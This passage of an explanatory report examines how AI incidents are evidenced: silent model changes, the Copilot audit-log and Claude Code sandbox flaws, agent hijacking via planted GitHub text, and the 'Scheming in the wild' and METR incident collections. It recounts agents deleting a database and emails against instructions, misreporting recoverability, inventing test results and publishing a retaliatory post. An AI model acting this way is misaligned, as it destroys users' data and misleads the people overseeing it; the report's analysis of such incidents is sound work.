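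States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June, and on October 14 the attorneys general of eight more states filed their own complaints. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not count as eight independent investigations. Also on October 14, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four private suits in San Francisco, after about a dozen earlier ones. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

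The private plaintiffs mostly have to connect a particular conversation with a particular injury. The states, by contrast, mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, so the company's public statements are part of the case. A record of specific and accurate disclosures would help OpenAI defend itself against that charge.

Brooks wants money, warning labels, automatic alerts to a user's emergency contact, regular disclosure of safety tests and an independent monitor to audit OpenAI. The demands Milton lists do not include a better way for users to report a problem.

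## Why do companies change models without announcing it, and can outsiders tell?

In May 2025, after an update had made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to it. On September 27, a user posted evidence on X that ChatGPT was sending some messages to a model users had not selected. The next day, OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed in a statement, reproduced by Simon Willison, that the company had "started testing a new safety routing system".

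OpenAI announced the plan but not the start of the test. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), which OpenAI posted on September 2, describes sending some conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected", for example when the system detects "acute distress". Turley's phrase, "sensitive and emotional topics", covers many more conversations than that. The Decoder pointed out that ChatGPT didn't notify users when it switched models. Users also couldn't turn the switching off, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a subscriber who called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater".

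*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), by a pseudonymous user, examines 48 exchanges and the technical data that ChatGPT attaches to each reply. Some replies were labeled "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model missing from OpenAI's documentation, including a reply to the harmless remark "It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus" (Nexus was the user's name for ChatGPT). The labels came from OpenAI's own system, so they are good evidence of which model answered, but they are weaker evidence of what triggers a switch. The selected model answered "Distil that last reply for me" but not "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which Lex treats as proof that personal language is the trigger. One pair of messages can't establish that, since the conversation before each message may also have mattered.

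### Quiet fixes, product changes and tests

Companies make unannounced changes to models for different reasons, though users tend to see any such change as secret tampering. Some are quiet fixes made in response to a report. Others are routine product changes made for another purpose, such as speed or cost, that alter the model's behavior as a side effect. Claude Code's lower default effort was a change of this kind, although Anthropic did announce it. Companies also test changes on only some users, and those changes may disappear when the test ends.

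OpenAI built its router in response to reports that ChatGPT had mishandled people in distress, and was still testing it when users found it.

Users can seldom tell why a model seems to behave differently. Suppose someone reports a threatening reply and can't get another one a week later. The company may have fixed the flaw, rewritten the hidden instructions for an unrelated reason, or moved the user out of a test group. Or the model may still produce such replies, but only rarely.

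### Reasons to say nothing

The best reason for not announcing routine changes is that there are so many. A company that runs 20 A/B tests at once can have more than a million (2²⁰) combinations of settings in use, and a user couldn't work out from a list of changes which combination produced a particular answer. Announcing a test can also bias its results, because people who know they have the new version may rate it differently.

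The strongest argument for fixing a model without announcing it is that an announcement can help attackers. Blocking one harmful prompt often leaves close variations working, and a description of the blocked prompt shows attackers where to start. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) similarly advises public catalogs of AI hazards to leave out models' unsafe replies, because skilled attackers could use them to find ways around safety filters.

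A company may also not know whether its fix works. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, engineers need about 300,000 test conversations without the fault to be 95 percent confident that the rate has fallen below that. Announcing a fix that didn't work would give users false confidence.

Lawyers object that a notice admitting a dangerous flaw could help people who are suing over it. US federal courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of negligence, but that protection may not cover a public explanation of what was wrong.

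These are better reasons for delaying an announcement or leaving out details than for never announcing the change. Once a fix has reached everyone, a company can publish the dates and the kind of behavior without publishing the prompt that caused it.

In January 2026, Google removed AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, for some questions about liver tests after *The Guardian* found misleading medical information in AI Overviews. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that two of the named searches no longer produced a summary. Google told reporters, "We do not comment on individual removals within Search." TechSpot relayed warnings that rephrased questions could still bring up misleading summaries. People who had already relied on the removed summaries would have learned of the problem from the press, if at all.

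### What software security does differently

Software companies have dealt with similar problems for decades. When a security flaw becomes public, an authorized organization can give it a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog. Companies, researchers and customers use the number to refer to the same flaw, and scanning programs use it to find computers still running the faulty version. The person who found the flaw normally tells the company privately and publishes after the repair, so that customers are warned without attackers getting a head start.

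Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat criticized AI developers for fixing flaws silently and discouraging people who report them. They proposed assigning CVE numbers to security flaws in AI, and suggested that people who find a flaw apply directly to the CVE Program if the developer refuses to assign a number.

The CVE system fits chatbots imperfectly because a CVE number is most useful to customers who have to install an update, and a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can update it for everyone at once. Microsoft relied on this argument in 2025, in a case that shows the argument's weakness.

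On July 4 of that year, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, sometimes summarized a file without recording this in the audit log, which companies use to check who has accessed what. A user could also cause the omission by wording a request in a certain way, so a dishonest employee could have read files unnoticed. Korman reported the flaw immediately.

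Korman describes what followed in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. Microsoft marked the report "reproducing" on July 7. When Korman went to add evidence on July 10, Copilot already behaved differently, though the status hadn't changed. He suspected that Microsoft would now say it could not reproduce the flaw. When he asked what was happening, Microsoft changed the status to "develop" without explanation.

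Microsoft eventually rated the flaw "important", scheduled a full fix for August 17 and allowed Korman to publish the next day. But it refused to assign a CVE number, at first saying that customers did not need to do anything, and told him on August 14 that it had no plans to disclose the problem. heise online's *AI assistant* also reported that Microsoft did not tell affected customers or the public.

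Customers did have something to do, because the fix only made new log entries more reliable. A company investigating a theft of files from that June would still have had a log that might have gaps. Secrecy also gave little protection against attackers, because Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. A quiet fix can also discredit the person who reported the flaw. If Korman had not kept evidence from before July 10, anyone who tried to check his claim might have concluded that he was wrong.

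A dispute over Claude Code is more favorable to the company. The researcher Aonan Guan found a way around Claude Code's limits on which internet addresses it can contact. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Anthropic replied that its own team had found the flaw and released a fix on March 31, 2026, three days before Guan's report. The fix was also visible in a public code repository. If those dates are right, Anthropic did not use Guan's report to fix the flaw without telling him. But Guan objected that the flaw had no CVE number and did not appear in the release notes. Microsoft's argument about automatic updates is weaker here because Claude Code runs on users' own computers, where old versions can remain in use.

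Guan also showed that text planted on GitHub could hijack AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. All three companies paid for the finding, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Anthropic paid $100 and Microsoft's GitHub $500, but none published an advisory. Developers of other agents with the same weakness had to learn about it from Guan.

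In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a formal process for investigating unexpected or concerning model behavior and reporting it publicly, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). The company still decides for itself which behavior is concerning.

### Grok's scores in November 2025

When a company doesn't announce a change, outsiders can look for one by asking a chatbot the same question many times, then doing so again later. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) did this in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, using a pseudo-scientific statement that begins with real ideas from evolutionary biology and ends with the unsupported conclusion that migration and mixing threaten the genetic "integrity" of populations. They asked Grok, Claude, GPT and Gemini models to rate the statement's scientific reliability from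 0 to 100 and to reply with only a number.

These are the scores for Grok 4 on the web and through the API:

| | October 27 to November 3 | November 8 to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Web, mean score | 33.2 | 71.0 |
| Web, standard deviation | 30.6 | 2.0 |
| Web, range of scores | 10–92 | 70–75 |
| API, mean score | 24.8 | 24.8 |

In the earlier period, two people who asked Grok the same question could get almost opposite answers. A week later, Grok consistently rated the statement as fairly reliable science.

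Scarso and colleagues found no official explanation for the change in Grok. On November 7, Musk reposted a message that cited sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's hidden instructions. The study describes the change as happening "overnight", but it has no measurements between November 3 and November 8, so the change could also have come in stages.

### Is the difference larger than noise?

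The method has four steps:

1. Keep the prompt identical and start a new chat each time, so that earlier messages can't affect the answer. Scarso and colleagues also used two accounts in different browsers.
2. Repeat the prompt often enough to learn how much the answers normally vary.
3. Measure something that should stay the same, such as the answers to a control question.
4. Calculate how often random variation alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

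For the last step, a common test divides the difference between the means by its standard error, which is the typical size of the error in that difference. With *n* runs in each period, the Grok scores give

*t* = (71.0 − 33.2) / √((30.6² + 2.0²) / *n*) ≈ 1.23 × √*n*

Scarso and colleagues do not state *n* for the web version in these two periods. They used 15 runs in some later web tests, so the table includes *n* = 15 and two smaller values.

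| Runs in each period (assumed) | *t* | Chance of a difference this large if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 5% |
| 10 | 3.9 | 0.4% |
| 15 | 4.8 | 0.03% |

Five runs would leave some doubt, and ten or more would leave very little. But the test assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, which seems unlikely for the earlier period.

The ranges allow a check without that assumption. If the lowest early score was 10 and the mean was 33.2, the share *s* of early scores that were 70 or higher must satisfy

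70*s* + 10(1 − *s*) ≤ 33.2

so *s* can't be more than 39 percent. In the later period, every score was at least 70. If each run still had a 39 percent chance of that, ten in a row would happen about once in 13,000 attempts, and five in a row about once in 116. This treats the early sample as typical of Grok at the time, which is a riskier assumption if the sample was small.

Asking one question in each period would have been nearly useless. A user who got 72 both times would have noticed nothing, and one who got 10 and then 72 would have been right that the model had changed, but only by luck.

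In the control tests, all the models gave an accepted statement about natural selection an average score of 95 to 100 and a discredited theory of inheritance 0 to 5, so Grok had not begun to give high scores to everything. The steady API score suggests that the cause was in the web version's product layer.

Nobody can tell from the scores which part of that layer changed. The jump could have come from new hidden instructions, as Musk's repost might suggest, or from a switch to another model. Two weeks later, Scarso and colleagues tested a faster model, Grok 4 Fast, through the API, and it gave the statement a 70 in all 20 runs. The web version may have begun sending such questions to that model, but this is a guess, and the researchers write that they do not know the cause.

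The scores also can't show what anyone at xAI intended. Someone may have wanted Grok to be friendlier to such claims, or an engineer may have wanted more consistent answers and got them without checking what this particular answer would be.

Researchers who test only the API, as most do, can miss changes that ordinary users see. In a later test, in February 2026, the web version of Grok 4.1 Fast rated the statement 0 in 13 of 15 runs, while the API version still gave it about 75. In November, Claude Opus 4.1 had refused to rate the statement in all 15 runs on the web but scored it 25 every time through the API.

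### Five chatbots over 30 days

Scarso and colleagues had four snapshots over four months. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) measured chatbots every day from September 13 to October 12, 2026, through the same apps ordinary users have. It covered Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. The chatbots scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5, and of 15 imagined reforms on a scale from 1 to 5.

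Vasilyev ran each prompt twice a day in new chats. The two runs differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points on the presidential actions, which gives a baseline for noise. Answers from consecutive days differed by slightly more, probably because the order of the items changed daily. Against that background, Vasilyev identified changes in three services:

- Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training data. On six days in September it said August, and on those days its comments were 16 percent longer and it rated the reforms as less contested. Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same name.
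- Mistral's comments became about three times longer on September 27, and its scores became milder. Vasilyev's account had just moved to a new interface. Mistral's release notes mention the move, but its documentation does not say which model the new version uses.
- Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral scores on five days between September 15 and 21. It returned to normal on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published instructions for Opus 5 had not changed, and Vasilyev does not know the cause.

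The Sonnet result comes from a permutation test, which makes fewer assumptions than the calculation for Grok. Vasilyev compared the six unusual days with 23 ordinary ones, leaving out a day on which Sonnet gave both dates. He then made the same comparison for all 475,020 ways of choosing six of the 29 days, to see how often chance would produce a difference as large. For comment length, chance would do so less than once in 10,000 times.

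A chatbot's statements about itself are poor evidence on their own, as the "seventeen" clip showed. Sonnet's answer about its training data is useful because it changed on the same days as behavior that Vasilyev measured separately.

The Opus result is less secure. Vasilyev identified the unusual days by looking at the data, so an ordinary test on those days would have exaggerated their significance. Comparing all days before the release with all days after it reduces this problem, and 11 of the 12 measures still differed significantly. But a test that shuffles days freely treats each day as independent, and neighboring days often resemble each other, so a temporary drift can look more significant than it is.

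For every chatbot except Mistral's, scores for presidential actions changed less over 25 days than they differed between two companies' chatbots on the same day. Most users would not have noticed the changes, but a researcher or business that depended on consistent scores could have had a serious problem without any warning from the company.

### Allegations of sabotage against Claude

A company can also make a change that is almost impossible to detect from one conversation, as Anthropic did with the invisible safeguards in Claude Fable 5, for which it apologized in June 2026. The safeguards covertly altered users' requests, according to Wright's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's technical documentation, but users could not tell when it was happening to them. The invisible safeguards lasted two days,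 according to Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026).

In late November, some users alleged that Claude was secretly damaging their AI projects again. Levytam (2026) reported in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* that Anthropic denied having trained Claude to sabotage anyone's work and attributed some of the reports to the model's excessive caution. Some of the accusers had pressed Claude until it confessed. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, replied that interrogating a model proves nothing.

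Controlled comparisons are better evidence, though they can also mislead. Huxiu reports that in one outside test of the allegation about Claude, the apparent damage shrank to a 7 percent gap after Xinya Du corrected the experiment. That gap was not statistically significant. The result doesn't disprove the allegation, because a small test can miss a small effect, but it removes one reason to believe it.

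Anthropic's denial may well be true, but the company's conduct in June made it harder to believe. Anthropic now promises a notice and a label whenever Claude switches to a less capable model. If it always does so, users who see no label can rule out a switch as the cause of a poor answer. Outsiders could check for unlabeled interference by giving Claude matched programming tasks, some for AI development and some not, and comparing the results over many runs.

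## What makes a user's account credible evidence?

Some users who accused Claude of sabotaging their projects offered Claude's confession as proof. People with other complaints have offered screenshots, links to whole conversations, or months of saved logs. These kinds of evidence can prove very different things, and a sincere user may have only the weakest kind.

### What each form of evidence can prove

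| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A retold story | Someone says it happened | The exact words, and whether it happened at all |
| A screenshot | The exact words, if it is genuine | Editing, earlier messages and settings |
| A shared conversation link | The service produced these words in this order | The user's saved memories and personal instructions |
| Full logs | What the system did, when, and how often for this user | Why it did so, and whether others had the same trouble |
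| A reproduction by someone else | The system can behave this way under known conditions | Whether it did so for the first user |

A user's account can become more credible when other people later report similar behavior. Deepa Gupta quoted Sydney in a forum post, but the quotations were uncorroborated until February 2023, when strangers posted replies from Sydney in the same style.

Screenshots are easy to fake, because anyone can change the text of a web page in their own browser and capture the result. A genuine screenshot can also mislead if it leaves out an earlier message asking the chatbot to play a villain.

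Shared links are much better evidence than screenshots. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) write in *Scheming in the wild* that links "cannot be doctored or faked". This is nearly true of the conversation's text, since the company's own servers supply the page. But the page may not show the memories and personal instructions that influenced a reply. Links also exist mainly for chatbots, so someone whose agent deleted files may have only a screenshot or a log.

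Logs like Stella Laurenzo's can show a change that no single conversation would. The user could alter them, but forging thousands of consistent files would be hard, and the company can compare the logs with its own records.

Reproduction comes last in the table because it doesn't depend on trusting the person who complained. Unlike a log, however, it doesn't show what happened in the original conversation. When a reporter got hostile replies from Copilot by repeating the emoji prompt, he showed that Copilot could behave that way, but this didn't confirm that it had done so to anyone else.

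### A fake that reached a newspaper

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and people soon posted alarming examples. One real answer recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. Another appeared to suggest that a depressed person jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. *The New York Times* reported that answer as real, then published a correction because the screenshot was fake. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that many faked screenshots were circulating, including some that showed dangerous answers about depression and smoking during pregnancy that Google had never given.

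The fake was believable partly because the real glue answer was so absurd. Outsiders could hardly tell the two apart by searching again, since the same search might produce a different summary or none. Google could check its records, but it had an interest in calling bad examples fake. Reid's statement was more credible than a plain denial because she admitted in the same post that some of the strange answers were real.

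### Why a model's confession is weak evidence

When a user asks an agent why it deleted a file, the model receives the conversation so far and writes a plausible reply. It has no record of the calculations that led to the deletion. It can reread its earlier messages and sometimes its written reasoning, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that such reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produced an action.

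The question also affects the answer, as Grok's apology and its refusal to apologize showed. A user who demands to know why the model lied is likely to get an apology for lying, whether or not "lying" describes what happened.

A model's confession can mix claims that need different checks. Investigators can check claims about its actions against logs, and can ask the company about claims involving the product, such as ChatGPT's false assurance to Allan Brooks that it had reported itself. Nobody outside the company can check a claim about a motive, and even its engineers may not be able to. One coding agent in the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues invented results to make a repair look successful, then said it did so "so you'd stop being angry". That explanation doesn't establish the motive, because it is only more text from the same model, but the invented results are still evidence of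 a flaw.

### The Replit database

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs, and describing his progress on X. More than a week into the project, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes.

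Lemkin posted screenshots of the agent's replies. The agent wrote that it had deleted the data without permission and had "panicked". It also told him that Replit's rollback feature, which restores an earlier version of a project, could not recover the database. Lemkin tried the feature anyway, and it worked.

The agent correctly reported that it had deleted the data, but wrongly said the data couldn't be recovered. Its claim that it panicked is impossible to verify. A user who believed the whole account might have given up on recoverable data.

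Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responded publicly within days. He confirmed that the agent had deleted production data from a live app and said this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He wrote that Replit had begun separating test databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. He also said that backups existed and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, which explains its false statement about recovery. He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

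Masad's acknowledgement was prompt and unusually clear. He treated the missing separation between development and live databases as Replit's problem, rather than blaming Lemkin for building on a live database. Amazon, by contrast, later blamed an engineer's permissions for the Kiro outage. Masad's confirmation also made Lemkin's screenshots much stronger evidence, because Replit had its own records of the project.

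Replit's fix, separating databases, was specific enough for customers to check, but it was narrow. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a December 2025 post claiming that Replit's agent had wiped a codebase during a test run and lied about it. The fix would not by itself prevent that. There is much less public evidence for the December case than for Lemkin's.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

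*Scheming in the wild* is the largest attempt so far to turn such posts into evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the user or developer intended. They also count "scheming-related" behavior, which may be only misaligned or only covert.

The researchers' software searched X for posts from October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026, that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model then discarded clearly irrelevant posts but was told to keep borderline ones. Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts, including text inside images, and scored the strength of each post's evidence from 0 to 9. Finally, the researchers merged posts about the same event.

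| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Candidate reports | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Credible reports, scoring 5 or more | 895 | 0.49% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

A post scores 5 if it contains clear evidence, such as a screenshot, and a mundane explanation is less plausible than a scheming-related one. It may still score 5 if the evidence is partial, the behavior is minor or the source is somewhat doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. One scored 8 and none scored 9.

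Merging reports of the same event mattered because a single dramatic story can account for a large share of posts. Of the 895 credible reports, 112 were about an agent that removed hundreds of emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, while she told it to stop. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program for building personal agents.

The merging is imperfect. For example, the researchers counted five Replit posts as five incidents, although two described the deletion of the live database, two described the wiped codebase, and one was a round-up of failures by several companies' agents. Lemkin's case, which happened before the study period began, appears to have been counted twice. A few such errors hardly affect a total of 698, but the researchers inspected only groups of three or more posts, and their list of software gives Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for "manual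 review".

### What the missing 99.5 percent means

About one candidate report in 200 passed the scoring. The candidates can't show how often AI systems scheme, because they are posts, not a sample of conversations, and nobody knows how many conversations their writers had without posting anything. Satyen K. Bordoloi, a journalist in Mumbai, made this mistake when he divided the 698 incidents by the number of candidates, got 0.39 percent (0.38 is closer), and concluded that AI systems show no scheming 99.61 percent of the time.

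Not all the rejected reports were false. Many were jokes, advertisements, reports of ordinary factual errors or complaints about political bias. But Claude's instructions also required a score of 0 for any post without a transcript, even a truthful one. They excluded users who seemed to be in a "paranoid/conspiratorial frame of mind", which would rule out some people whose delusions a chatbot was encouraging. Everything in Husk's "seventeen" clip happened, but it would probably have been rejected as a mundane error.

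Because so few candidates passed, those that did are also harder to trust. If Claude wrongly passed just 0.25 percent of the roughly 182,500 other candidates, about 460 of the 895 reports that passed, or half, would be false.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of nine language models. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

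κ = 1 − Σ(i,j) (*i* − *j*)² × *O*(i,j) / Σ(i,j) (*i* − *j*)² × *E*(i,j)

Here *O*(i,j) is the number of posts that got score *i* from one rater and *j* from the other, and *E*(i,j) is the number expected by chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares each difference, a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

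The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe as exceeding the agreement between humans. The comparison favors Claude, because the consensus was usually an average of two ratings and so contained less random error than either one. If the experts' errors were independent and of similar size, a third expert of equal skill should reach about 0.76. Claude also scored highest of the nine models on these same posts, and the highest of several scores tends to overstate a model's ability. Claude seems to have judged about as well as another expert.

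But 52 posts can't establish how often Claude passed a false report. Even if Claude had made no such errors, the true rate could be as high as 5.6 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The actual rate is probably far lower, since the test deliberately included difficult posts and most of the 183,420 were presumably easy to reject. Having people reread a random sample of the 895 would be a better check.

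### A fivefold rise

The number of incidents rose much faster than the number of people complaining:

| | First month | Last month | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Candidate reports | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

The increase in incidents is too large to be chance. The other two rows make it unlikely that the increase came from people talking more about AI, or more about AI misbehaving, but they don't rule out growth in the use of agents. If five times as many people let agents edit their files and the failure rate stayed the same, there would be about five times as many deletions, while general complaints about AI might hardly change. OpenClaw and several models designed for agent work came out during those five months.

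Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept this. The possible causes they list are more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting and changes in the models' tendencies. They write that their method can't measure those tendencies without the total number of interactions.

Later counts from the same think tank have been uneven. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reported 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July and 1,664 for the year so far. If the methods are comparable, June's figure was half that of the study's final month, even though people were still using agents. Monthly totals may depend a good deal on which products are new and which stories are spreading.

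### Objections to the study

Shaffer Shane and colleagues can't confirm that a screenshot is genuine or complete. Their main safeguard is to score posts lower when the context is unclear, and they suggest contacting posters when more certainty is needed. They also recommend using more share links in future.

Several of the researchers' examples depend on a model's confession. In one, an agent recommended a design that kept it in a central role, then "admitted" to a "control bias" when the user confronted it. The user may have suggested that explanation. The researchers advise extra caution about cases that rely on a model's written reasoning, and the same caution should apply to confessions. Cases in which someone can confirm that files were deleted are stronger evidence.

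Bordoloi objected most strongly to the word "scheming", which he thinks implies a self that wants something and plans to get it. He has a point about how readers will understand it. Under the study's definitions, an agent that misreads "clear the cache" and erases a drive can count as scheming-related, though most people would call that a mistake. The researchers' charts use the milder phrase "AI misalignment incidents". They concede that the line between following instructions badly and pursuing a different goal is "inherently blurred", and that poor understanding may better explain the worst data losses.

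But Bordoloi goes too far in saying that failures of capability or permissions can explain all 698 cases, since he examined hardly any of them. He also proposed randomly sampling the chats of about 100 users instead. Random sampling is the right way to measure a rate, but that sample is too small. If each user had 100 chats and the behavior occurred in one chat in 10,000, the researchers would have a 37 percent chance of finding no cases. Only a company can easily draw a large enough sample.

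Before this study, Summerfield and colleagues had made a more fundamental criticism of scheming research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language, when researchers read too much into ambiguous signs and relied on memorable anecdotes without proper controls. In their view, claims about scheming also relied too much on anecdotes, often from artificial tests that pushed the model toward bad behavior.

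Shaffer Shane and colleagues list the same weaknesses among the limits of laboratory research and present reports from ordinary use as a partial remedy. Nobody set up Lemkin's project to make an agent misbehave, so the objection about artificial tests doesn't apply to it. But a collection of 698 selected posts has no control group, so it is still open to the objection about anecdotes. The researchers reply that the posts show certain behaviors can occur outside a laboratory and suggest what to test next. That is a reasonable use of anecdotes, but headlines about a fivefold rise rely on them for a stronger claim. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which favors this kind of monitoring, also treats the study as an early proof of concept and notes that public sources have "real limits".

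News coverage removed some of the qualifications and added mistakes. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* gave the sample as "over 18,000" transcripts, a tenth of the real number. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) logged news of the study as an AI incident.

### The agent that attacked a programmer

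The only case to score 8 began on GitHub in February 2026. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, closed the proposal because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published a blog post that named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

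Most of the record, including the proposal, the rejection and the attack, was public from the start, and Willison (2026) described the exchange soon afterward, on February 12. Hardly anyone disputed what had happened, but people did dispute who was responsible. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's (2026) post *Malicious AI*, objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

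Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, had already offered two possible explanations. A person might have ordered the attack or told the agent to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the behavior might have developed from the agent's "soul" document, a description of its personality that both the owner and the agent could edit. He thought the case was alarming either way, since a person could use many such agents to harass people. But anyone using the case as evidence of what agents do unprompted needs to know which explanation is right.

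The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication, and he apologized to Shambaugh. The agent's instructions, which he also shared, contained no order to attack anyone but did include the line "Don't stand down". He could not say which model had introduced or changed some of the wording.

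These details support the second explanation without proving it. The owner had a strong motive to deny ordering the attack, and his anonymity makes him hard to question. He had also switched the agent between several companies' models, so no single company had a complete record. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that he then deleted the machine the agent ran on, which removed the best chance of an independent check. The AI Incident Database's copy of one of Shambaugh's posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), shows that its editors included "Allegedly" in their title for the case. That word seems right for the claim that the agent acted by itself, though the attack certainly happened.

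Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to its post rather than to his account or the full GitHub discussion. The post was authentic, but it left out context, as a cropped screenshot does.

Ars Technica then published an article with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. His blog blocked AI programs, and he guessed that a chatbot had invented the quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotations. Shambaugh could refute them easily because his actual words were online. Someone who had described the attack only in an interview would have had more trouble.

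### METR's 44 cases

The evaluation group METR assembled a smaller collection from very different sources. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions:

- 18 came from METR's own tests of models' capabilities.
- 21 came from the long technical documents that Anthropic publishes with its models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post.
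- 2 came from companies that shared them anonymously.

None of the 24 cases METR published came from a user's post. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and it believes most of the cases occurred during real use.

METR had full transcripts from its own tests, which are better evidence than almost any screenshot. For the other cases, it often had only a short description chosen by the company. Those cases are closer to secondhand accounts, though from a source with access to the logs. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. It also selected the most interesting of more than 100 successful cheating attempts in its tests, so the 44 cases, like the 698, can't be used to estimate a rate.

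A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the detailed grading here too, scoring how far each agent had exceeded its task and how hard its deception would have been to discover. Seven of the cases came from Anthropic's document about Opus 4.7 itself, so people have good reason to check those scores.

The two collections probably miss different things, because users can report only what they notice and companies choose what to publish. Both are also tiny compared with the companies' own records. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed an Axios report from September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior, though many may turn out to be minor.

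In 25 of METR's 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR concluded that routine checks could have caught all 44, because no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. Without such checks, a user in one of the five cases might have had nothing to report.

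## Which user reports reach the incident databases?

METR and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience each looked for particular kinds of misbehavior. Three public databases cover AI failures more broadly and keep adding new cases. Human editors run the AI Incident Database (AIID). AIAAIC is a curated collection of incidents and controversies. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to sort news articles.

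### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can send AIID a source, anonymously if they wish, by giving its web address, title, author, date and text. AIID calls these sources "reports", but most are news articles and few come directly from users.

Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out the rules for what happens next in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. An editor checks whether the event already has an entry, then asks five questions:

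1. Did a specific event happen?
2. Did it involve an identifiable AI system?
3. Did the AI help cause the harm, so that it probably would not have happened in much the same way otherwise?
4. Was there real harm, or near harm that something outside the system prevented?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

If all the answers are yes, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters and chooses a date. A danger that has not yet led to such an event counts as an "issue", which is close to what Longpre and colleagues call a flaw or hazard. By mid-November 2026, the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was number 1828. McGregor (2026) reports in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that the collection held 6,173 sources in May.

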